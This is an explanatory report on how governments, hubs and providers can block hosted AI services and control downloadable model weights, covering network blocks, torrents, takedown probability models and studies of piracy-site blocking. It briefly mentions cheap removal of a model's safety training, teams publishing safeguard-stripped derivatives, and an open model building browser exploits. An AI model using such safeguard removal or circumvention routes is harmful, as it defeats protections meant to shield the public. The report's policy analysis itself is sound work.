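# Blocking Hosted AI Services and Controlling Downloadable Model Weights

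## Hosted services, weight files and the ways each can be restricted

An artificial intelligence (AI) model can reach people as a hosted service or as a file of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A hosted service runs on its provider's computers, and people use it over the internet through an app, a website or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). People can run a weight file on any machine with suitable software and enough memory, without connecting to the company that trained the model. Governments, courts and companies have tried to restrict both forms. Governments have blocked chatbots, AI companies have closed their services to whole countries, and developers have sent legal notices to websites that carried their model files.

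Many models are available both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and three days later stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot still planned to publish the full weights by July 27 so that other organisations could host the model. The newsletter Interconnected explained that, under Moonshot's earlier terms, a hosting company could download the weights, run them and sell access without a deal with Moonshot. An order against one company's service can therefore leave the same model on sale elsewhere.

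### Weights, copies and derivatives

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the numerical parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Grok-1, which Elon Musk's company xAI published in March 2024, has 314 billion. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024), in *17th March 2024*, gave the download size as 318 gigabytes, about one byte per weight, and thought running the model would probably take 320 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a home computer has. A quantized copy stores the weights less precisely to save space. At half a byte each, Grok-1's weights would fill about 157 gigabytes. Such a copy usually performs a little worse but runs on cheaper machines.

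An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download. Most such models are not open source in the usual software sense, because their developers withhold the training data and training code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) describes a range of arrangements between fully private and fully open models. For instance, a company may let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) through an API, which changes how the model behaves without giving customers the weights.

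Weights can also leak against their developer's wishes. A thief may break into a company's servers, or someone with legitimate access may pass the file on, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can alter them to produce a derivative, for example by training the model further or merging it with another. This can be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. People can also run an altered model without having the skill to alter it themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the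 safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes how derivatives are themselves modified and redistributed, in chains that often cross several jurisdictions.

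### One prompt through a hosted service

When someone sends a question to a chatbot's website, the browser first needs the site's numerical internet address, its IP address. It gets this by sending the site's name to a resolver, a server in the domain name system (DNS). Most people use their internet provider's resolver. The browser then opens an encrypted connection to that address. Because one address may serve many sites, the opening message usually includes the site's name in readable form. The internet provider can see that name, the address and the amount of data that passes, but it cannot read the question.

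The company behind the chatbot sees much more, including the question itself, the account, the IP address and often a phone number or payment card. Its software can screen each question before the model processes it and each answer before the user gets it. Bengio and colleagues list logging, filtering, flagging abnormal activity and complete shutdown among the measures available to whoever deploys a model. Toh and Jain add that the deployer can set rate limits, investigate abuse, revoke an individual user's access and update the safeguards.

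These parties can stop different things. The internet provider can cut the whole connection. The AI company can refuse one question, suspend one account, block users in one country or close the service for everyone. An app store can stop offering the app, but the website will still work. If the AI company rents its computers, the cloud company that owns them can switch them off. The user's own machine holds only past questions and answers, so it cannot answer new questions by itself.

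Circumvention means reaching a blocked service by another route. A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts the user's traffic and sends it through a server elsewhere, often abroad, so that the traffic appears to come from there. A reseller buys access from the AI company and forwards its own customers' questions, so the AI company sees the reseller's account and may not know who wrote each question.

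### One weight file from developer to user

A developer who publishes weights usually uploads them to a model hub, a site that stores and distributes model files. The best known is Hugging Face, based in New York. Madduri's *P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads*, an engineer's account of the file-distribution tool Dragonfly, reports more than a million models on Hugging Face and more than 10,000 on ModelScope, the hub run by the Chinese company Alibaba. Single files often exceed 10 gigabytes. Each file has a web address that combines the publisher, model name, version and file name. When a program requests that address, the hub sends the file or redirects the program to a separate store for large files. For a private or gated model, the request must also include a token, a string of characters tied to an account.

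When someone requests a file, the hub's operator can see which file it is and the IP address the request came from. The operator can refuse the request, require registration first or remove the file for everyone. The user's internet provider can see a connection to the hub and a large transfer, but not the name of the model. The developer learns only what the hub passes on, such as the number of downloads.

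In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher further trained an existing open model on more than 130 million posts from an extremist board on the forum 4chan and uploaded the result to the model hub Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Visitors could try it on the site or download it with one click. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a model, according to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating model marketplaces* (2024). Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the model but offered to keep it online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let people run it without technical skill. The staff later decided to block access, but this did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

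Once the file is on a user's own machine, prompts and responses don't cross the internet. The powers that Toh and Jain ascribe to a host, from monitoring to discontinuing the model, no longer apply to that copy. Other parties may still have some control over it. A user who rents a computer from a cloud company depends on that company, and anyone who offers the downloaded model to the public becomes a provider and gains a provider's powers over their own users.

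Copies can also multiply without the hub recording them. Madduri gives the example of a company that wants a model of about 130 gigabytes on 200 machines. If each machine downloads it separately, the hub sends out 26 terabytes. With Dragonfly, one machine fetches the file and the 200 share its pieces among themselves, so the hub sends about 130 gigabytes and records roughly one download. Staff can also load the file in advance for machines with no internet connection.

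A mirror is a site that copies or relays another site's files. If the original site deletes a file, a mirror that stored its own copy can still offer it, but one that only relays requests cannot. After China blocked Hugging Face, mirrors became a common way for users there to get models.

### Torrents

A torrent distributes a file without a central host. xAI released Grok-1 this way, so torrents are used for official releases as well as leaks. The publisher's software cuts the file into pieces and computes a hash of each one, a short string of digits that would almost certainly change if anything in the piece changed. A small description lists the file's name, the length of the pieces and all their hashes. The software then hashes this description to produce the info-hash, which identifies the whole torrent. In the original version of BitTorrent, the info-hash is 160 bits long and usually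 written as 40 characters.

Each participating computer, called a peer, fetches different pieces from different peers, checks every piece against its listed hash and discards any that fail. It also sends its pieces to peers that lack them, so a file gains sources as more people download it. The original publisher can leave once the remaining peers together hold every piece.

To join, a user needs only a magnet link, a line of text that contains the info-hash. *Extension for Peers to Send Metadata Files* (Hazel and Norberg, 2008) specifies how a program that has only this link can request the description from other peers, in blocks of 16 kibibytes. The program then hashes the description and compares the result with the info-hash in the link. A web page with a magnet link therefore holds neither the weights nor their description, and the link is short enough to send in a chat message.

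The program still has to find the other peers. Early torrents relied on a tracker, a server that keeps a list of them. A tracker is a choke point: many users depend on it, and a court can order its operator to stop. Loewenstern and Norberg (2008), in *DHT Protocol*, specified a replacement, a distributed hash table, which spreads the list over the participants' own machines. Each machine, or node, picks a random 160-bit number as its identifier, the same length as an info-hash. The distance between two such numbers A and B is

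distance(A, B) = A XOR B

where XOR compares the numbers bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they agree. With four bits instead of 160, the distance between 0101 and 0110 is 0011, or 3, and the distance between 0101 and 1101 is 1000, or 8. Nodes whose identifiers lie close to a torrent's info-hash store the addresses of its peers. A program that wants the torrent contacts the closest nodes it knows. They return peers if they have any, and otherwise the closest nodes in their own tables (up to eight), which the program contacts next. It repeats this until it can find no closer node, and then adds its own address to the list.

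A newly installed program needs at least one working contact before it can start, but any working contact will do. Peers are not anonymous, because they need one another's IP addresses to exchange data, and an investigator who joins the torrent can collect those addresses too. Each info-hash identifies one exact set of files. A quantized copy or a derivative has a different info-hash, so a list of forbidden hashes would not include it until somebody added it.

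### Network blocks, shut-offs, takedowns and seizures

A network block stops users in a territory from reaching a site that is still online. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) catalogues many ways to block a site. The common ones interfere with the lookup of the site's address, the delivery of data to that address, or the opening message that names the site, all of which come before the user's question.

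DNS blocking interferes with the lookup. Aaron (2026) distinguishes three versions in *SAC127*, a presentation for the security committee of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. The resolver can answer that the site does not exist, return the address of a different site (perhaps a page with a legal notice), or not answer. The block affects only people who use that resolver, and about 21% of users worldwide use public resolvers, such as Google's or Cloudflare's. It can also block more than intended, because a block on a domain covers everything under it, including email.

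To block a service by IP address, an internet provider sets its routers to discard data bound for that address, whichever DNS resolver supplied it. This also blocks unrelated sites at the same address, and the service can move to a new address. Filtering by server name is more precise. It requires network equipment that can inspect passing traffic, read the site's name in the opening message and break off the connection if the name is on a list. Newer forms of encryption can hide the name. A user can avoid DNS, IP address and server name blocking with a VPN, as long as the VPN itself remains reachable.

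In a provider shut-off, the AI company ends access for some or all users. It can identify users by account, phone number and payment card as well as IP address, so changing DNS resolvers does not restore access and a VPN hides only the IP address. A takedown removes a file or link from the site that hosts it, usually after a legal notice, and users everywhere lose access to that copy.

Authorities can also act against a site's domain name. As Aaron explains, the companies that register and administer domain names can suspend one, which stops it from working worldwide. In a seizure, the authorities take the name from its owner and may redirect it to their own page. The servers may be unaffected unless the authorities seize them too, and an owner who still has the files can republish them under another name.

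### The four stages of control

Developers can start controlling weights before anyone downloads them. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers filter hazardous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned, and test what an attacker could get from the model by fine-tuning it. Developers can also release a model in steps. Z.AI, a co-author of the framework, reports that it first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

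Tse and colleagues regard the hubs and the businesses that deploy downloaded models as the main remaining points of control after a model's weights are released. They also mention encrypted weights that would run only with an authorised key held on the graphics chip, but nobody has yet demonstrated this on a model as large as the leading ones.

| Stage | Who can control the weights, and how | Does a hosted service have this stage? |
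|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer filters training data, tests altered versions, and delays or withholds the file | Yes: the provider tests the model and decides who may use it |
| While distributed | Hubs and mirrors remove or gate files; internet providers block hubs | No: no file circulates |
| When acquired | Hubs check identity or require users to accept a licence; a law may forbid download or possession | No: the user opens an account but receives no copy |
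| When run | The owner of the machine decides, whether user, cloud company or new host | Yes: the provider handles every prompt |

Opening an account with a hosted service gives the user permission to use a model, and the provider can withdraw that permission the next day. It is a little like acquiring a model, and the provider can require the same proof of identity that a hub might. The two middle stages apply to a hosted model only if its weights are published or leaked.

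## Theory: why a service can be stopped and copies are hard to recall

Open-weight models have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, because once the weights are public, people can copy them and pass them on indefinitely. In 2002, Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues made a similar argument about songs, films and software in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. They predicted that copy protection would not end file sharing and that lawsuits probably would not either. According to LWN's *Microsoft examines the Darknet*, they presented the paper at a workshop on digital rights management (DRM), the technology publishers use to restrict copying.

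### The darknet argument

By "darknet" they meant all the networks and technologies people use to share digital content, from file-sharing programs to discs that friends lend each other. (The word now usually refers to hidden websites.) Their argument has three premises:

1. Some users of any widely distributed object will have it in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy an object if they can and if it interests them.
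3. Users have fast connections to one another.

The argument depends mainly on the first premise. Copy protection that stops nearly everyone still fails if one expert breaks it, because everyone else can copy the expert's unprotected version. *DarkNet* (2002), a Princeton CITP blog post about the paper, calls this the "break once, infringe anywhere" model.

Sharing also needs people who put files into a network, a network that carries them, devices that play them, a way to search and somewhere to store copies. Biddle and colleagues interpret the history of file sharing as a series of attacks on these parts. Early music sites kept their files on central servers, often at universities and companies, and most disappeared soon after copyright holders sent legal letters. Napster, which started in 1999, left the songs on its users' machines but kept a central index. A court ordered it to refuse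 certain searches and later to police the whole network, and users left as the index shrank.

Gnutella, the next popular system, had no central index and no operator to sue. It was still vulnerable because most users downloaded without sharing, so a tiny fraction of machines supplied most of the files, and lawyers could find those machines' IP addresses. If the courts closed every global index, Biddle and colleagues expected people to return to sharing among friends, this time with encryption and much larger disks. A few enthusiasts who belonged to several circles of friends would carry popular titles between them.

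### The premises applied to weights

Biddle and colleagues exclude military, industrial and personal secrets from their darknet argument, because the owners do not distribute them to thousands of anonymous customers. The weights behind a hosted service are a secret of this kind. They thought subscription television gave films little protection, because a subscriber with a $100 video card could record and share them. A chatbot subscriber can record only the chatbot's answers, which might help train another model but are not a copy of the original. The darknet argument therefore doesn't apply to a hosted model until its weights are leaked or released.

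A hosted model can become downloadable quickly. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on October 23, 2026, and promised the full weights by November 4, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Moonshot published them on that date, twelve days after launch, and until then it could still have withheld them.

The first premise fits published weights better than it fitted DVDs, because published weights have no copy protection to break. The encrypted weights that Tse and colleagues discuss would add protection, but the 2002 argument would still apply, because one person who extracted the unencrypted weights could supply everyone else.

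Whether the second premise holds depends on the model. Biddle and colleagues expected sharing among friends to work extremely well for the twenty most popular books or songs, since almost any circle would include someone who had them. A famous model is in a similar position, but the only copies of an obscure derivative with thirty downloads may be on disks whose owners have forgotten about them.

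Internet connections are much faster than when most Gnutella users had 56-kilobit modems. The comparison between music files and model weights is weakest for the devices needed to use them. Any home computer of 2002 could play a song, but few people own machines that can run the largest open-weight models.

### Counting copies and counting decisions

Suppose *n* copies of a file are online and a campaign removes each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that every copy disappears is

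P(all removed) = pⁿ

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 50, the chance of removing every copy is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The campaign would remove 45 copies on average and leave five, and one is enough for new copying to start. If enforcement improves to 99% per copy, the chance of removing all 50 rises to about 61%, but with 500 copies it falls to 0.7%.

This result depends heavily on whether the copies are removed independently. If all 50 copies sit on one hub that obeys a removal order with probability 0.9, the chance that they all disappear is 90%. If they are split evenly among five hubs that each decide separately with the same probability, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance of full removal therefore depends on how many separate decisions a campaign has to win, which may be far smaller than the number of files. A mirror that only relays a hub's files does not add another decision.

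Hosts' decisions can also be partly linked. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one new law makes all 50 hosts delete the file, and that otherwise they decide independently as before. The chance of complete removal is then about 10.5%, almost all of it from the law. A campaign against scattered copies is most likely to succeed when the hosts share a jurisdiction, parent company or supplier.

If nobody knows that a private disk exists, the probability of removing its copy is close to zero, and so is the probability of removing every copy. But a copy that its owner never shares gives nobody else access, so making a file hard to get is often a more realistic aim than erasing it.

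The same formula applies to a network block on a hosted service, with routes in place of copies. A user needs only one working route, such as a VPN or reseller, and if ten routes each fail with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten fail is 35%. If the provider switches off the model, every route stops working at once, because they all lead to machines that the provider controls.

### Re-uploading

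The calculation so far treats removal as a single event, but people can upload a file again. Let each public copy lead to new uploads at a rate *r* and disappear at a rate *m*. Starting from N₀ copies, the expected number after time *t* is

N(t) = N₀ e^((r − m)t)

Copies multiply if *r* is greater than *m* and die out if *r* is smaller, though dying out can take a long time. If each copy has a re-upload rate of 5% a week and a removal rate of 10% a week, the expected number of copies takes about 78 weeks to fall from 50 to one.

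If the re-upload rate r is 12% a week, slightly above the removal rate m, the number of copies doubles every 35 weeks on average, but a small population can still disappear by chance. In the standard model of this process, the probability that all copies eventually vanish is (m/r)^N₀, where N₀ is the initial number of copies. This probability is 83% for one copy, 16% for ten and about 0.01% for fifty. An order has a good chance of succeeding if it arrives when a leaked file has one public copy, but may have almost no chance a week later.

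Uploads can also come from private disks, however few public copies remain. Call their total rate *s*. When *m* exceeds *r*, the number of public copies settles around an average of

s / (m − r)

which is never zero. For a simple case, suppose that all re-uploads come from private disks, one every two weeks on average. If a hub takes a week on average to remove each, somebody who looks at a random moment will find at least one copy 39% of the time. If removal takes a day, the figure is 7%. Neither policy recalls the file, but the faster one makes it much harder to find.

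These rates can change. When Napster's index shrank, users left and took their files with them, so uploads fell along with the number of copies. Publicity about a takedown could instead increase uploads. Realistic values can only come from observing removed models. After a hosted service is shut off, both *r* and *s* are zero unless someone has leaked the weights, because users have nothing to upload.

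### Download time and memory

How readily people copy a file depends partly on its size. The time to download a model is

time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ connection speed

A model with 65 billion parameters, the size of the largest in Meta's original LLaMA family, takes up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Downloading it at 100 megabits per second takes about 2.9 hours. A copy quantized to 4 bits per parameter is about 33 gigabytes and takes 43 minutes. On a 56-kilobit modem, the quantized copy would have taken 54 days.

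At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is a file of about 500 gigabytes, which takes 11 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the cloud company Hyperstack measured its download at 1,561 gigabytes. According to Runpod, another cloud company, Moonshot stored some parts of the model at 16 bits, which raises the average to about 4.5 bits per parameter. At the same speed, the download takes about 35 hours. That is slow but not much of an obstacle, and a single portable disk can hold the file.

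Running the model is much harder than downloading it, which happens once and needs only disk space. The machine must reread large parts of the weights for every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, so for reasonable speed the whole file normally has to fit in fast memory, with room left for the conversation. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its guide *Kimi K2.6* lists a requirement of about 640 gigabytes of graphics memory for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. Kimi K3 can "barely fit" in a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), and needs at least sixteen of the older B200s. A user's post on the hub page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* puts the combined memory of eight B300s at about 2,300 gigabytes.

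| Model | File size | Download at 100 Mbit/s | Graphics memory to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 billion parameters, 16 bits | 130 GB | 2.9 hours | More than 130 GB |
| 65 billion parameters, 4 bits | 33 GB | 43 minutes | More than 33 GB |
| 1 trillion parameters, 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 44 hours | More than 2,000 GB |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 500 GB | 11 hours | About 640 GB |
| Kimi K3, as published | 1,561 GB | 35 hours | About 2,300 GB (eight B300s) |

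People without such a server can rent one. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 older H100 chips at $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. Renting makes little sense for casual use. Willison gives Moonshot's price for the equally large K3.1 Pro as $10 per million output tokens, so an hour's rent would buy 6.4 million tokens from Moonshot.

Hardware requirements also fall after release, so the cost barrier that memory creates gets lower with time. The group QuantTrio has published a version of Kimi K3 that stores most of the model at 2.5 bits per parameter and fits on a server with eight H200s, an older chip. Another user, in *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, proposes keeping the weights in the ordinary memory of second-hand servers. This memory is slower, but it might be fast enough because K3 consists largely of 896 specialised sub-networks and uses only 16 of them for each token.

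Size also limits the supply of copies. QuantTrio asks for donations on its download page because large files are expensive to host. A volunteer who would keep a 33-gigabyte file online for years may not do so for a 1.5-terabyte file. The largest models may therefore have fewer independent hosts, and most of their users will depend on a cloud company or a hosting business. This brings back some of the choke points that downloading was supposed to remove.

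### Filters that look for known files

Recognising forbidden files automatically can raise the removal rate. A filter can compute each file's hash and compare it with a list of forbidden files' hashes. This works well against exact copies on a hub, because the hub has the complete file.

An internet provider sees only encrypted data, which differs with every connection even for the same file, so it cannot compute the file's hash. The size of the transfer does little to identify the file, since a backup or a few video games could also total 130 gigabytes. Biddle and colleagues anticipated this and found it hard to imagine how anyone could observe encrypted sharing between people who know each other.

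Altered copies get past the filter even where it can read the file. As with torrents, the file's hash changes when someone quantizes the weights, trains them further, or packs them in a password-protected archive. A hub could compare the weights themselves, since a quantized copy stays close to its original. This takes more computing than a hash check, would become less reliable the further a derivative was trained, and would not work on password-protected archives.

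Publishers in 2002 hoped to solve this problem with watermarks, hidden marks that would let a playing device detect and refuse pirated files. Biddle and colleagues knew of no watermark that could survive simple changes to the file. They also pointed out that on an ordinary computer, a user can replace the software that checks for the mark. Both objections also apply to a model that people run with open-source programs.

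Biddle and colleagues viewed fingerprints more favorably. These are marks that differ for each customer and identify whoever leaked a copy. A developer who shares weights with a few outside testers could mark each tester's file this way. Testers might blur the marks by combining several copies, as Biddle and colleagues warned for media files, but the risk of being identified could still discourage a leak. Once a file has leaked, a fingerprint can't help the developer recall it.

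### Raising the cost for most people

The darknet argument shows that some people will get the file, but a government may be satisfied if most people don't. *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, a speech against copy protection, rejects the defence that DRM at least slows down average users, because they don't need to break the lock themselves. They only need to search for a copy that someone more skilled has already unlocked.

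This reply depends on searching being easy, and Biddle and colleagues were more careful on that point. They wrote that even weak copy protection is highly effective if people share only within isolated circles of friends, while even sophisticated protection fails if copies reach everyone instantly. Real networks fall between these extremes, so the effectiveness of protection depends on how fast a file spreads through them. They thought that in 2002 people had to be very determined or very short of money to download a film they could rent for a few dollars. How much the difficulty of searching matters is an empirical question, and the best measurements come from media piracy.

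How easily someone can run downloaded weights depends on the model's size. Someone who finds a 4-bit copy of a small model can run it on a good home computer that evening, much as the speech describes. Someone who finds Kimi K3 still needs a server. Most people will use whatever hosted version is convenient, and if the authorities close the well-known ones, many will switch to a different model. Biddle and colleagues similarly advised businesses to compete with pirates on convenience and low cost, because extra security makes the legal product less attractive.

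Whether a restriction succeeds also depends on its purpose. If a government wants to keep a chatbot out of schools or reduce a foreign company's market share, stopping 95% of users is a success. If it fears that a handful of people will use a model to attack a power grid, the remaining 5% may include those people. They have the strongest reasons to search for a copy, and some can pay for a server to run it.

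### The value of delay

Unlike a song, a language model loses much of its appeal when a better one appears, so an order that only slows the model's spread might still be useful.

How much blocking a hosted service achieves depends on how soon an equally good model can be downloaded. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) estimated this delay using a common scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

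Other measures give somewhat different gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average lag of four months for the period since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, so Raschka's figure could be too low. The gap has probably shrunk, though. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart that uses a related Artificial Analysis index, shows the gap peaking at nearly ten months around December 2024 and ranging from about two to three and a half months more recently.

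Suppose thieves published the weights of a leading closed model on the day of its release, and a court somehow removed every copy. On Raschka's estimate, people would be able to download a model with similar scores about three months later, so the order would delay access to such a model by roughly that long, unless governments also restricted the later model. Withdrawing an open-weight model can achieve even less. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and those of its stronger successor 100 days later.

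An old model does not become less capable, however. The newsletter Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models make a given task much cheaper once they can do it. Someone who wants help with one task may therefore not need the best model available. A model that can find a way into a certain kind of industrial controller will still be able to do so in five years, unless someone has fixed the controller by then.

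The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* assumes that open models lag closed ones by about six months. It argues that, if the closed models are aligned and the open ones dangerous, the closed models will have that time to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy. In computer security, even a few weeks can matter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, used fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to build working attacks on six releases of the browser. Those attacks stop working on each computer once it installs the update.

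Postponing the release of model weights for three months delays everyone. Taking them down for three months after release gives defenders less time, because it delays only people who have not yet downloaded the file, and the most determined users will probably have been among the first to download it.

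## Natural experiments: what website blocks and shutdowns did to media piracy

The darknet argument leaves open how many people give up when a file becomes harder to find. Economists have measured this for films and television by using website blocks and shutdowns as natural experiments. These are events that researchers did not arrange but that affected some people much more than others.

Pirated films reach viewers through several kinds of sites. A cyberlocker, or file host, stores files that its users upload. A link site lists links to copies on cyberlockers but stores no films itself. A torrent site such as The Pirate Bay helps people find torrents.

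*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes removing source files from cutting routes to them. When the US government closed the cyberlocker Megaupload in 2012, the copies stored there went offline and every link to them stopped working. When internet providers block The Pirate Bay, or police close a link site, the files stay in place and people can look for another way to reach them.

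### Comparing heavily and lightly affected users

Paid streaming was growing quickly in these years, so a simple comparison of the months before and after a block would give the block credit for growth that was coming anyway. Most of the studies therefore use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among affected people) − (change among comparable unaffected people)

Suppose visits to a paid service rise by 30% among people who used a blocked site and by 20% among people who never did. Researchers using this method attribute the extra 10 percentage points to the block. This is right only if visits by both groups would have followed the same trend without the block. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the trends matched in the months before the block.

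The comparison group can be people in other countries. In Britain, Danaher and colleagues had no untouched group, because the six internet providers under court order had 98% of the market. They compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users and non-users instead. In simplified form, their model is

% change in visits to paid sites = common trend + β × earlier monthly visits to blocked sites

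For the largest set of blocks, in 2014, the estimate of β was 1.04%, so someone who had made ten visits a month to the blocked sites would increase their paid streaming by about 10% more than someone who had made none.

### Blocks and closures of a single site

Dutch courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay and related sites. *Baywatch* (Poort, Leenheer and colleagues, 2014) studied the effects using a consumer survey and a new technique for monitoring BitTorrent. A small group of respondents downloaded less or claimed to have stopped, but the share of the Dutch population who downloaded from illegal sources did not change. The monitoring showed slight changes in the distribution of Dutch peers, which *Baywatch* attributes more to publicity about the block than to the block itself. The 2013 working-paper version reported no "lasting" net impact, which does not rule out a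 temporary one.

British internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay in May and June 2012, when it reportedly had 3.7 million users in the country. Danaher and colleagues got browsing records from a company that pays people to let it track their computers. For privacy reasons, the company released only averages for ten groups of users, sorted by how often they had visited the site. Visits to The Pirate Bay fell by 80% to 95%. The heaviest users went from 231 visits a month to 12. Their monthly visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103, and to VPN sites from 0.6 to 1.7. Danaher and colleagues found no lasting increase in paid streaming.

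By that count, the heaviest users replaced only about a tenth of their lost visits with visits to other torrent sites. But visits are a poor measure of downloads, because a user may download several films in one visit or none.

In June 2011, German police closed kino.to, a link site with 79% of the market for pirate streaming. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) examined the web browsing of 20,000 people that year, 5,000 each in Germany, France, Italy and the UK. Germans reduced their visits to piracy sites by only 4.5% compared with users in the other three countries. People who had used kino.to cut theirs by about 27%, far less than its market share would suggest, because many moved to other sites. Germans did not visit cinema websites, licensed video services or Amazon's DVD pages noticeably more than before.

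After the closure, visits to piracy sites rose by about 35% among Germans who had never used kino.to but clicked on news articles about it. Most of the increase came from readers of articles that named other sites or suggested that viewers need not fear prosecution. These readers may already have been curious about piracy, so the articles may not have caused the whole increase.

The closure also left German authorities with more sites to pursue. Over the next six months, an existing competitor called movie2k.to and a new site called kinoX.to each took about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest.

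### Why blocking many sites worked better

The British courts ordered the same six providers to block 19 more video piracy sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. For the 2014 blocks, Danaher and colleagues had monthly records for 24,620 people over seven months. Visits to the blocked sites fell by 88%. Affected users also visited unblocked piracy sites less often, but those visits were already falling slightly, and the researchers make no claim about the size of the effect.

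The 2014 blocks increased affected users' visits to paid streaming sites by 7% to 12%. The 7% estimate covers everyone in the panel, and the 12% estimate covers only people whom the company tracked for all seven months. The 2013 blocks increased visits by about 8%, but this result is less certain. Under a more cautious statistical test, a difference that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the blocks had no effect.

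These gains are small in absolute terms. Affected users averaged 2.37 visits a month to paid sites after the 2014 blocks, so the blocks added about one visit per person every four to six months. Danaher and colleagues estimate that the blocks led to 0.9 to 1.5 million extra streaming sessions a month across Great Britain.

The raw averages also show a less regular pattern than the estimate. People who had hardly used the blocked sites increased their visits to paid streaming sites from 1.5 to 2.2 a month. Those who had visited the blocked sites 10 to 50 times a month increased theirs by less, from 2.6 to 3.1. The 122 heaviest users more than tripled theirs, from 1.0 to 3.2. The full model uses data on individuals over time and adjusts for people who join or leave the panel, but a small group of very heavy users may still account for much of the effect.

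Danaher and colleagues attribute the different effects of blocking one site and blocking many to the effort of switching. Someone who loses a favourite site probably knows another. If the familiar alternatives are blocked too, that person has to find a new site, learn how it works and judge whether its files contain malware, and at some point a subscription becomes less trouble.

The 2013 results count against another possible explanation, that a large wave of blocks frightens people by showing that the authorities are serious. Fear of the law should have reduced visits to both unblocked cyberlockers and unblocked torrent sites, but only visits to the cyberlockers fell. Several of the blocked sites were link sites, which send people to cyberlockers and not to torrents, so losing them would make only the cyberlockers harder to search. Danaher and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment in which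 Sivan, Smith and Telang moved pirate links lower in a search engine's results. People then watched significantly more films legally, although nobody had blocked any sites.

### Removing the files

The US Justice Department seized Megaupload's servers on January 19, 2012. The site held about 25 million gigabytes of data and had at one point accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) measured the shutdown's effect on film sales by comparing 12 countries where the site's popularity differed. In the month before the shutdown, nearly 17% of internet users in Spain had visited Megaupload or its streaming site, compared with just under 2% in the United States. Digital sales and rentals rose more in the countries where Megaupload had been more popular. Danaher and Smith estimate that the shutdown raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to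 8.5% over the following 18 weeks.

Cinemas did not benefit in the same way from Megaupload's shutdown. In *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (2017), Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer compared weekly ticket revenue in 14 countries for films that had been available on Megaupload and films that had not. The average effect was negative, and only films showing in a large number of cinemas gained. They suggest that pirates had been recommending smaller films to people who then bought tickets.

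The effect of losing Megaupload's files is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened that week. Police arrested the site's founder and some of its managers, and visitors to the site saw a government warning about piracy. Peukert and colleagues describe how many rival cyberlockers then closed or limited their services. Fileserve, for example, let people download only files that they had uploaded themselves, which made it useless for sharing. One prosecution changed what many hosts did, much like the single new law in the earlier calculation about linked removals.

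Cyberlockers were vulnerable to this kind of pressure because few companies ran them. *Movie Pirates of the Caribbean* (2018), a later study of 15 cyberlockers, traced 58% of their videos to two hosting providers. Three of the cyberlockers looked like competitors but had the same owner.

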